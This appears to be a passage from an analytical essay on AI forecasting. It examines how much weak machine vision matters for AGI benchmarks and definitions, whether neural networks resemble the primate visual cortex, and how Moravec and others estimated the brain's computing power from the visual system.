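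However, o1-mini received each grid as rows of digits, not as a picture. In a grid 15 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are about 15 digits apart in the text. After the enlargement they are about 30 apart, and if the answer also doubles in width and height, the model has to write four times as many digits without a mistake. anokas calls this a problem of perception, which is a fair description because the model has to recognise a shape before it can reason about it. But the problem comes from how the model handles long text, so a better image encoder would not have changed the result.

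Wang and colleagues point out that people also find an ARC puzzle far harder when they get it as rows of digits. But on the normal coloured grids, people's success doesn't depend on a puzzle's size, according to data that anokas cites from a study in which about ten people attempted each puzzle.

Models got better at large grids without any change to their vision. In an earlier experiment, *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* found that GPT-4 solved only 13 when given 50 of the most straightforward puzzles as text. Most models before OpenAI's o3 struggled once the example grids totalled more than about 512 cells. anokas put o3's limit at perhaps 4,096 cells, and o3 solved 366 of the 400 public puzzles. So the enlargement test supports Khoja and Hiscott's claim that low ARC scores understated how well models reasoned, but it doesn't show that better machine vision was what they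 needed.

### What the 2026 ARC scores measure

ARC's organisers have since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid, and developers normally pass the grids to a language model as numbers. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, says that researchers have rarely treated ARC as a vision problem, although people usually see the puzzles as pictures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. This is strong evidence that a model can find difficult rules in grids of numbers, but not that it could find them in a photograph of the same puzzles.

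ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. After each move, the game returns at least one frame, a 64 × 64 grid of numbers that stand for colours. A single frame has 4,096 cells, about as many as o3 could handle in a whole puzzle. Developers connect the model to the game through software called a harness, which can pass on the numbers or turn them into a picture.

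In March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5% on these games, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% on a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the record of earlier moves and thoughts it works from.

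Better handling of that record therefore accounts for the extra 37 points. If Astra had been losing games on the standard harness because it couldn't make out the frames, a better record of earlier moves would probably not have raised its score to 99.9%. Both scores show that a model can follow objects moving in two dimensions, which is good evidence of spatial reasoning. But they are weak evidence of sight, because a model that receives the frames as numbers can follow the objects without an image encoder, as a blind chess player can follow a game from the names of the squares.

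### Mathematics and work on a screen

If weak vision held back reasoning in general, the best models should also do badly on hard problems that contain no pictures. FrontierMath, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of written mathematics problems with answers a program can check. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the one problem no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

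The same model, Astra, scored only 71% on Surge AI's test of specialist charts. It did research-level mathematics even though it couldn't read the other charts. The broad form of "required in use" is therefore false for machines, as it is for blind people. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because mathematicians already write down nearly everything that matters to a proof.

Office software is less favourable to models with weak vision, because it is designed for people who can see. OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a model 369 tasks on a real computer, such as changing a spreadsheet or editing an image. People completed 72% of them. The best model, GPT-4, completed 12%, working from a written list of the buttons, menus and text fields instead of seeing the screen. Screen readers for blind people use the same kind of list. The vision version of GPT-4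 completed about 5% when it had only screenshots.

In 2024, then, a text description helped models more than vision did, even for work on a screen. That advantage had disappeared by March 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld, working from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

The newer OSWorld 2.0 distinguishes between tasks a model completes in full and tasks for which it earns partial credit. These two scores can be very different. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model does each one correctly 90% of the time, whatever happened before. On average it gets nine steps right, for a partial score of 90%. But it completes the whole task only

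0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of the time. An employer who needs a finished tax return cares about the 35%. Someone who wants to know whether the model can read a screen learns more from the 90%, because a model that couldn't read it would fail at most of the steps.

Neither score shows why a step failed. A model may click the wrong icon because it misread the screen, forgot what it was doing or misunderstood the request. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without a written description of the screen, as Lott did with the IQ test.

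### Whether AI research needs good vision

AI research is the work that matters most for forecasts, because a system that could do it might speed up everything else, including machine vision. Most of it happens in text. Researchers write code, read error messages and compare numbers. They often look at graphs, but an AI system could directly read the numbers behind a graph of a model's progress during training.

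Some parts do require sight. Someone who works on image generators has to look at the images, and a new data centre needs people or machines that can see cables. The effect of such tasks on the pace of research depends on their share of the work. Suppose they take up a share v of researchers' time and still go at human speed, while AI makes everything else s times faster. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

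1 / (v + (1 − v)/s).

If visual work takes up 5% of research time and AI makes only the rest 10 times faster, research as a whole goes 6.9 times faster. Even if the rest took no time, research could go at most 20 times faster. If visual work takes up 20% of the time, those factors fall to 3.6 and 5. Nobody has measured this share, and the calculation ignores the possibility that people could do the visual work in parallel, which would reduce the delay. But for any plausible share, weak vision would slow automated research without preventing it.

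*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines "recursive AI" as a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and says it could arrive before or after AGI. The paper also warns that poor visual reasoning makes it harder for AI agents to work in complex digital environments, though this matters more for office software than for programming. If recursive AI comes first, a forecaster who is waiting for machines to see well could be right about when AGI, as the paper defines it, will arrive, but expect its main effects too late.

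### Ten abilities with equal weight

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

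| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

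Four of the ten points for visual processing are for perceiving images and video, three for generating them, two for visual reasoning (such as mentally rotating or folding a shape) and one for scanning a complex picture, such as a maze. GPT-5 earned two points for perception and two for generation. Requiring generation is odd, since most well-educated adults can't produce a realistic video. Hendrycks and colleagues defend it as a way to measure imagination, but people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images, can still be intelligent.

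Visual processing is worth 10 of the 100 points, so a system with full marks for everything else could apparently miss up to half the visual points and still score at least 95.

That calculation understates how much vision counts, because other abilities also include visual items. Four of the working memory points are for remembering images, scenes and films, and two of the reasoning points are for Raven-type picture puzzles. With these, vision is worth at least 16 points. A system without vision could score at most 84, and any system would need at least 11 of the 16 visual points, or 69%, to reach 95. A few more points depend on pictures, such as the one for quickly naming objects in a slideshow.

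By the same count, weak vision accounts for 11 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, or about a quarter. It lost six points in visual processing, three in visual working memory and presumably the two for puzzles in pictures. With perfect vision, it would have scored 68.

Some requirements are also stricter than "a well-educated adult" suggests. To earn the point for spatial memory, a system has to score above 80% on VSI-Bench, the test with videos of real rooms, but people average 79%.

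Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They chose equal weights because an ability that predicts a person's general intelligence may not predict an AI system's. They also warn that a total score can hide a crippling weakness, as with a system that scores 90 but, like a person with amnesia, can't store any new memories.

### Averages that punish a zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to using an ordinary average because it lets excellent mathematics make up for a complete lack of memory. One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, each written as a fraction of 1. A single zero makes the result zero, so by this measure a system without vision has no general intelligence, however well it does everything else.

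Fourati uses a whole family of averages, which depend on a number p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and below 0, low scores pull it down even more. Fourati averages the results for values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%.

The formula breaks down when a score is zero and p is below zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001. This is why GPT-5's geometric mean comes out at 16% although it scored zero for storing memories. The choice of this tiny number has a large effect. For a system with perfect scores except for a zero in vision, the geometric mean is

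(0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 0.25,

or 25%. If Fourati had used 0.001 instead, it would be 50%. For the same system, the full measure comes to about 38%. A blind person with full marks for everything else would also score 38%.

Fourati penalizes imbalance on the grounds that human abilities depend on one another, so someone who lacks one entirely usually has difficulty with much else. This argument is good for memory but poor for sight, because people blind from birth reason well. The measure treats both as equally indispensable because it does not account for which abilities depend on which.

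### What other definitions ask a machine to see

Forecasters who give dates for AGI often have different visual requirements in mind. The forecasting website Metaculus has two well-known questions. To count as "weakly general AI", a system must, among other things, answer school-leavers' mathematics questions from images of the exam pages and play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone. To count as the "first general AI system", it must pass a two-hour conversation test that can include images, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out such physical skills.

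The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines general AI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including architecture and graphic design. The definition does not average across occupations, so a system that surpassed people in every other job but was only a mediocre architect would not qualify. It therefore demands much better vision than the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which a system could miss nearly a third of the visual points and still score 95.

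In July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. The institute's median expert forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Vision can't explain the whole difference, since the forecasters come from different groups and the definitions also differ on robots and professional skill. But some of the difference comes from disagreement about what a machine has to be able to do, which a reader who sees only the dates might mistake for disagreement about the speed of progress.

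### Khoja's dates and the objections to them

Khoja and Hiscott expect routine engineering to close the gaps in visual processing, visual memory, visual reasoning puzzles, hearing and speed. They expect only the storage of long-term memories to require a breakthrough, because current models stop learning once their training ends.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers later reposted his article with Hiscott, Khoja added that the latest models had made him more confident in these dates.

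He doesn't explain how he arrived at them, but the 2028 date is close to a straight-line projection. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, the remaining 38 points would take about 37 months, from August 2025 to September 2028.

The line is a weak guide, though, because none of those 30 points came from storing memories. Without any points for that ability, a system could get at most 90, so it needs more than five of the ten available, and there has been no progress to extrapolate from. It must also lose fewer than five points across memory and vision combined. If it lost three for memory, it would have to lose fewer than two of the 16 for vision, which would mean almost fully human sight. Some items need both abilities, such as recalling the plot of a film two days after watching it.

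Khoja and Hiscott's argument that weak reasoning is mostly a problem of perception also rests partly on the enlarged ARC puzzles, which contained no images. Better evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that perception was the larger problem for older models, but that fixing it exposed mistakes in reasoning. High scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 have since made it much less likely that reasoning is the obstacle. This supports Khoja's forecast, but it doesn't show that vision has caught up.

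A harder question for the forecast is whether a system may use tools. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise "capability contortions", where strength in one area hides weakness in another. Their examples are using a very long working memory in place of lasting memory, and a search engine in place of reliable recall. A model that writes a program to compare two pictures because it can't see the difference itself is arguably doing the same thing. The best models of 2026 had already closed much of the visual gap with the help of such programs, but less of it without them.

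## Whether artificial vision works like the visual cortex

A program can find the difference between two pictures by subtracting one from the other, but few people would say that it sees as a person does. Neural networks that score as well as people without any tools raise the same doubt. This matters because some forecasters, including Jacob Cannell, argue that machines have already matched the visual cortex and will go on to match the brain's other abilities. They treat success at a visual task as a sign that engineers have found something like the brain's method.

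A network can match human vision by being as accurate, by making the same mistakes, or by having internal activity that resembles a brain's. Two students who both score 90% in an exam match in accuracy. If they also got the same questions wrong, a teacher might suspect that they had learned from the same book. If their rough working agreed as well, the teacher would be fairly sure.

### Comparing mistakes

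Two good observers agree on most pictures because both are usually right. Suppose a person and a network each name 90% of pictures correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pictures and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results match on 82%. Only agreement above 82% is evidence that they find the same pictures difficult.

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced a public benchmark that compares artificial neural networks with people and monkeys. For the human part, 1,472 people viewed pictures online for a tenth of a second each and chose which of two objects, such as a dog or a bear, each picture showed. Their answers, over 300,000 of them, showed how hard it was to tell the object in each of 240 pictures from each wrong alternative.

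Schrimpf and colleagues then subtracted the average difficulty of each pair of objects. To score well, a network therefore has to have trouble with the same individual pictures of dogs as people do. It gets no credit for confusing dogs with bears more often than with zebras, as almost any observer does. A network that never made a mistake could not get a perfect score, because people make mistakes.

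### Comparing activity inside a network and a brain

Internal activity is harder to compare because nobody knows in advance which unit of a network should correspond to which neuron. Researchers therefore fit a formula that predicts each neuron's activity from many units at once.

1. They show the same pictures to a monkey and to a network. Electrodes record how strongly each site in the monkey's brain responds, and a program records the output of every unit in one layer of the network.
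2. For each site, they use most of the pictures, often 90%, to find the weights w₁ to wₙ that bring a weighted sum of the units' outputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, as close as possible to the site's response.
3. They keep those weights, predict the site's responses to the remaining pictures, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real responses. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

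The third step is essential because, with thousands of units and only a few thousand pictures, the weights could fit the first set of responses almost perfectly by chance. Such a fit would fail on new pictures.

Even a perfect model of a neuron would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. Researchers estimate the best possible score, the noise ceiling, by showing each picture many times (about 50 in the monkey recordings for Brain-Score) and checking how well one half of the repeats agrees with the other. Suppose the averages of the two halves have a correlation of 0.6. The average of all the repeats is more reliable than either half, and a standard correction puts its reliability at

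2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75.

A perfect model would then have a correlation of √0.75 ≈ 0.87 with the recordings. If a network reaches 0.52, its corrected score is 0.52 / 0.87 ≈ 0.60. Some researchers report this corrected correlation. Others report its square, here 36%, which is the share of the explainable variation that the network predicts. The same result can therefore look better or worse depending on which figure they report.

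### Where the claim of a match comes from

The claim that networks resemble the visual cortex internally, as well as in their answers, goes back largely to *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014). The researchers recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the ventral "what" stream. The 5,760 test pictures showed animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables at varying sizes and angles, on unrelated backgrounds.

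Yamins and colleagues first tested thousands of small networks and found that those better at recognising objects also tended to predict the IT responses better. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks selected for good recognition. The best networks in the second group predicted the IT responses as well as networks that the researchers had selected for predicting them.

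They then built a larger network that matched people at recognising the objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted responses in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. No one had adjusted the network to fit brain data. It seemed that engineers would arrive at the brain's solution just by building networks to recognise objects.

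In 2018, Brain-Score tested whether this held for the networks that came next. It scored each network on how well it predicted neural activity in V4, neural activity in IT and people's mistakes, then averaged the three scores. The average rose closely with ImageNet accuracy among weaker networks, but Schrimpf and colleagues found no significant relationship above about 70% accuracy. The two networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy predicted people's mistakes considerably worse than an older, less accurate network did.

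### More computing, better mistakes, the same neurons

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, examined the trend more systematically. They trained over 600 networks of different designs and sizes on different numbers of photographs, then compared them with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT and with behaviour. If C is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations, their fitted curves are

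match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

As C grows, the last term in both formulas shrinks towards zero, so the match with behaviour approaches 1, the best possible score, while the match with neurons approaches only 0.48.

| Operations in training | Match with behaviour | Match with neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
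| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

These values come from the curves, not from individual networks. The match in behaviour approaches 1 extremely slowly. By the same formula, a match of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train an AI system, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Their results firmly establish that the two kinds of match diverge as training compute grows, but not that networks will one day make exactly the mistakes people make.

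More training improved the match most for behaviour, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. Adding photographs helped more than making the networks larger. Some designs, which apply the same small detectors at every position in the picture, matched the neurons fairly well before any training, so part of their score must come from how people designed them.

The limit of 0.48 is an average score over four areas, not the share of the visual cortex that networks have captured. It also isn't comparable with the 48.5% in Yamins's study, which is on a different scale and is a share of variation in IT alone. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) repeated the comparison on eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys and from scanners and scalp sensors in people. The match levelled off in all eight, but at different scores.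 In a comparison that used all the available recordings, the standard method gave 0.80 for one set of monkey data and 0.25 for one set of scalp recordings.

The scores also rose steadily as the researchers used more brain recordings to work out the weights, and for four of the eight sets the fitted curves would reach 1 with enough recordings. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from having too few recordings rather than from the networks.

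Gokce and colleagues also tried training the networks further on brain recordings. For one network, this raised the average match from 0.529 to 0.535, about 1% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, while its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The improvement grew with the amount of brain data, and they take this as a sign that the plateau comes from what the networks train on, not from a fixed limit of their design. They may be right, but a gain of 0.006 is weak evidence.

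### Better than people and less like them

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) go further in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, claiming that the match between networks and neurons has started to fall. They tested several hundred networks that other researchers had released over a decade. On a corrected version of ImageNet, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. Yet one of those four, from 2023, matched the inferior temporal (IT) cortex no better than a small network from 2019.

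It is less certain that the match with the brain falls than that it levels off. The line that Linsley and colleagues draw follows only the networks with the best match at each level of accuracy. Gokce and colleagues also tested popular networks released by others, and found them close to the level their own curves predicted. Both groups agree that better recognition no longer brings a better match, which is what matters for the claim that engineers will arrive at the brain's solution without looking for it.

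Linsley and colleagues also investigated why. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a photograph they found most useful for recognising the object. The researchers then calculated which pixels most influenced each network's decision. The network closest to people captured about half of the variation in their highlighting, and networks more accurate than that one matched it much less well. They relied more on features such as background texture or a watermark. A watermark has nothing to do with birds, but it can help a network identify one kind of bird if the same agency took most of the pictures of it.

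This is compatible with the finding that networks' mistakes become more human as they improve, because a network and a person can find the same picture difficult for different reasons. A dog behind a fence is hard to recognize both for a person who looks for its outline and for a network that looks for its fur, because the fence hides some of both.

Linsley and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects while relying on the parts that people had highlighted. This significantly improved the networks' match with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A company that only wants correct labels has little reason to train networks this way, so the difference between networks and brains may partly reflect developers' goals.

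### How one area relates to the others

All these scores compare one layer of a network with one area of a brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) added a test of how the areas relate to each other. It compared 47 networks for still images and video with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos.

On the usual test, the best networks did very well. They predicted activity in a person's visual areas as well as, or better than, another person's brain did. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, came first overall, but several networks with quite different designs and training were about as good. (Predicting as well as another person's brain is also less impressive than it sounds, since a scan of one person is itself noisy. An average of nine people's scans predicts the tenth much better.)

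Höfling and colleagues then looked at the whole pattern of scores for each area. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well and areas with different functions less well. For example, it might score 1.0 for V1, 0.6 for an area that processes shapes and 0.4 for one that processes motion. A network layer that scored 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9 on the same areas would look like a perfect V1 on the usual test but have the wrong pattern. Such a layer would probably contain a rich mixture of visual information from which a formula can extract almost anything, whereas V1 contains mainly simple features.

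These patterns were very similar from person to person. Every network fell short of the human level, and V-JEPA 2 did badly for most areas despite its high scores on the usual test. The main analysis of the patterns used a different measure, which fits no weights and checks whether two videos that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network. Since the researchers averaged each network's activity over the three seconds, they could have missed a resemblance in timing. But V-JEPA 2's poor results here are still good evidence that the usual test was too easy.

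### Prediction without a shared mechanism

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a more basic objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), which Höfling and colleagues cite. They argued that a network can predict brain activity without working like a brain, and that researchers seldom run the experiments that would show whether it does. For example, a zebra's outline and its stripes appear together in ordinary photographs. If a neuron in the brain responds to the outline and a unit in the network responds to the stripes, the unit's activity will predict the neuron's very well. To discover the difference, researchers have to test both with a zebra's outline without stripes, or with stripes on a sofa.

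The formula that links units to neurons makes this problem worse, because it can give weight to whatever happens to improve the fit. Gokce and colleagues compared several kinds of formula on six of their eight sets of recordings, and the standard kind had an average of 230 million weights. Testing the formula on new pictures shows that the fit isn't accidental. But if stripes and outlines also go together in the new pictures, the test can't show that the fit has the right cause.

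Networks with incompatible designs can predict activity in the same brain areas. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that every design tested predicted human visual areas equally well after training and fitting. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans. One network had to predict areas V1 to V4 from a single chain of layers, and it learned a sequence of increasingly complex features. Another had a separate branch for each area and predicted them accurately without learning such a sequence. At most one of these networks can be organised like the brain. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* adds that neuroscientists don't know how the brain encodes what it sees, so a network might predict firing rates that are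 only a side effect of the real process.

Brain-Score began from the opposite premise, that the networks whose function is most similar to the brain's will contain the most similar mechanisms. One of its defenders' replies comes from a control in the 2014 study. Yamins and colleagues calculated how well an imaginary system that always gave the correct label would predict IT, and it did significantly worse than their network. So correct labels alone can't explain the network's success at predicting IT.

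Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins offer a theoretical reason, the contravariance principle, to expect a deeper resemblance. A hard task has fewer possible solutions than an easy one, so systems that can do a sufficiently hard task should end up with similar solutions. Höfling and colleagues accept the logic but point out that networks have kept improving at recognition without becoming a closer match to the brain. Recognising photographs may not be hard enough to rule out solutions unlike the brain's.

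Experiments that predict the effects of an intervention most directly answer the complaint that the evidence is only correlational. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design artificial images that would make chosen sites in V4 respond more strongly than they did to natural pictures, and the images often worked. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, extended this kind of test to learning by predicting how IT changes after a monkey trains on new objects. These experiments don't fully establish a shared mechanism, because an accurate formula for a neuron's response is enough to control it, whatever circuit produces the response. Gokce and colleagues, who include Brain-Score's lead author, also accept that better prediction alone doesn't show that the mechanisms correspond.

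### What a forecaster can infer

A poor match with the brain is not a reason to expect general AI to be late. Networks overtook people on ImageNet while their resemblance to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex stayed flat or fell, which is direct evidence that human-level recognition doesn't require brain-like activity. Someone who thinks general AI is far off needs to show that there are things machines can't do. Differences in method can still matter in practice, since a network that relies on watermarks will fail when the watermarks change.

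The optimistic inference is weakened more because it assumes that networks have found the cortex's learning method. Measures of internal similarity compare what a network and a brain have learned, not how they learned it. Gokce and Schrimpf trained some networks with labelled photographs and others to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph without labels, and the match with neurons levelled off in both cases. A score that is much the same for different training goals can't show which of them, if any, the brain uses, and even a perfect score wouldn't settle the question.

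A weaker argument remains. Networks trained only to recognise things come to partly resemble the visual cortex, far more than earlier models did, so gradient descent and evolution must have arrived at some of the same features. This makes it more plausible that machines can learn what brains learn. But it gives no reason to expect reasoning or planning to follow on any particular date. The success of language models is much better evidence about those abilities.

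Nearly all the evidence for a match also comes from one part of what the visual system does. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* describes Brain-Score's vision benchmark as still covering object recognition and the areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. In the benchmark's original recordings, monkeys saw each still picture for a tenth of a second, and the score used only the response between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. That is enough time to recognise a cup, but the score leaves out most of what people do with their eyes in the next few seconds, such as judging how far away the cup is, following it if it moves and guiding a hand to the handle.

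The dorsal stream, which handles much of this, has received less attention. *STSBench* notes that few studies have tested it with natural scenes. One of them found that networks trained to estimate their own motion from video predicted the responses of its neurons better than networks trained to recognise actions, and concluded that the stream is specialised for estimating self-motion. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a network trained only to predict its next visual input. Its sensitivity to motion came to resemble that of a series of visual areas up to MT, which specialises in motion, and it matched real cells better than the alternatives tested.

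These results are promising, but they concern the perception of motion, and a network that perceives motion as MT does may still be unable to catch a ball. They also suggest that different parts of the visual cortex resemble networks trained for different goals, so a good match in IT doesn't show that a network matches the rest. A fair comparison of computing power between a network and the visual cortex depends on how much of the cortex's work the network does.

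## Estimating the computing power for general AI from the visual system

To estimate how much computing power general AI needs, several forecasters have picked a part of the visual system whose job a program can already do, measured how much computing the program uses, and scaled up to the whole brain. If a program needs one unit of computing to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain's work should take about 1,000 units. The forecasters then estimated when computers would be that powerful.

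Vision suits this method because people had working vision programs early and neuroscientists know more about the retina and V1 than about most of the brain. The method assumes that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing power for its size as the visual part. It doesn't treat vision as a prerequisite for general AI. To predict when general AI will arrive, a forecaster must also assume that people will know what software to run once they have a powerful enough computer.

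### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on this question for decades. In a 1976 essay, he argued that computers were still millions of times too weak for intelligence, and he compared computing power with the horsepower an aeroplane needs to take off.

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gives the calculation in full. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports on edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images per second. From his own work on robots, Moravec knew that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. To match the retina, a computer therefore has to carry out

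1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the whole brain comes to

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴

instructions per second, which is 100 million million.

The estimate for the retina hardly changed over the years, but the multiplier used to scale it up to the whole brain did. *Natural Language Processing* (1996) lists earlier estimates by Moravec of 1,000 MIPS for the retina, 1 million MIPS for the human visual system and 10 million MIPS for the brain. The multiplier there is only 10,000, and the total for the brain is 10¹³ instructions per second. A version of the argument quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* compares weights instead of volumes. It says the retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain weighs 75,000 times as much.

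Moravec's dates depend on the price of the computer. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Moravec used the lower figure in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and expected supercomputers to reach it, and human-level machines to arrive, by about 2010. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

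Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, also looked for independent support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded equally plausible.

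### How to scale up

The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg criticised the multiplier in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). The retina is a thin, highly specialised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do more computing for its size. He also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons. The retina has about 10⁸ neurons, and Sandberg estimated that the brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹², which makes it only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger by this measure. A smaller multiplier gives a smaller total, so by these numbers Moravec's estimate was ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that it might be ten or a hundred times too small.

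Sandberg then based a different estimate on the cortex. He assumed 10⁸ small groups of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them. He also assumed that each link carries 100 signals per second and that each signal takes one instruction. The total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec replied in the same commentary that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because a large neuron with many connections may do the work of dozens of small ones, and the evolutionary burden of either depends on its size. He accepted that the retina is unusual but didn't know which way this biased the result. The retina may have evolved to fit more computing into its volume than other tissue because eyesight matters so much and the retina has to be thin. Or better designs may have evolved elsewhere in the brain, where the tissue doesn't have to let light through. He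 rejected Sandberg's counting of signals because he thought the result of a computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

Moravec's reply is reasonable, but his multiplier is no better supported than Sandberg's. Nobody can test either multiplier without a program that does the work of some other part of the brain.

### An image classifier and V1

The LessWrong post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* moves the comparison from the eye to the cortex by matching V1 with CoAtNet-7, a Google image classifier with 2.5 billion weights. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second.

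CoAtNet-7 uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP to classify one image. The post assumes ten images per second, 280 million neurons in V1 and 86 billion in the brain, so the whole brain needs

(86 × 10⁹ / 280 × 10⁶) × 2.6 × 10¹² × 10 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

It makes a second estimate from the cost of training the classifier, 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A person takes about 18 years, or 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, to grow up. If the brain spreads its training over that time, it needs

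307 × 2 × 10²³ / (5.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,

where 307 is the same ratio of neurons as before. The post gives 5 × 10¹⁶, about half of what its own inputs produce. An error of that size hardly matters next to the other uncertainties.

A larger problem is that the visual cortex does far more than label still pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, which the author noticed only after collecting most of the numbers. Such a picture has about a quarter of a million pixels, while the eye has about 120 million rods. The brain also stitches together blurred fragments as the eye jumps around, builds something like a three-dimensional model, and follows things as they move or disappear from view. The estimate started from the assumption that a program already did the work of one brain region, and the author concluded that this "doesn't hold up". Hearing was no better as a starting point, because programs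 still couldn't follow one voice in a noisy room as well as people can.

These omissions bias the estimate downward, but the choice of V1 probably biases it upward. V1 mostly responds to edges, whereas the classifier recognises whole objects, which the brain needs several areas to do. If we instead compare the classifier with all the mainly visual areas, which have roughly 4.7 billion neurons, the multiplier falls from 307 to about 18.

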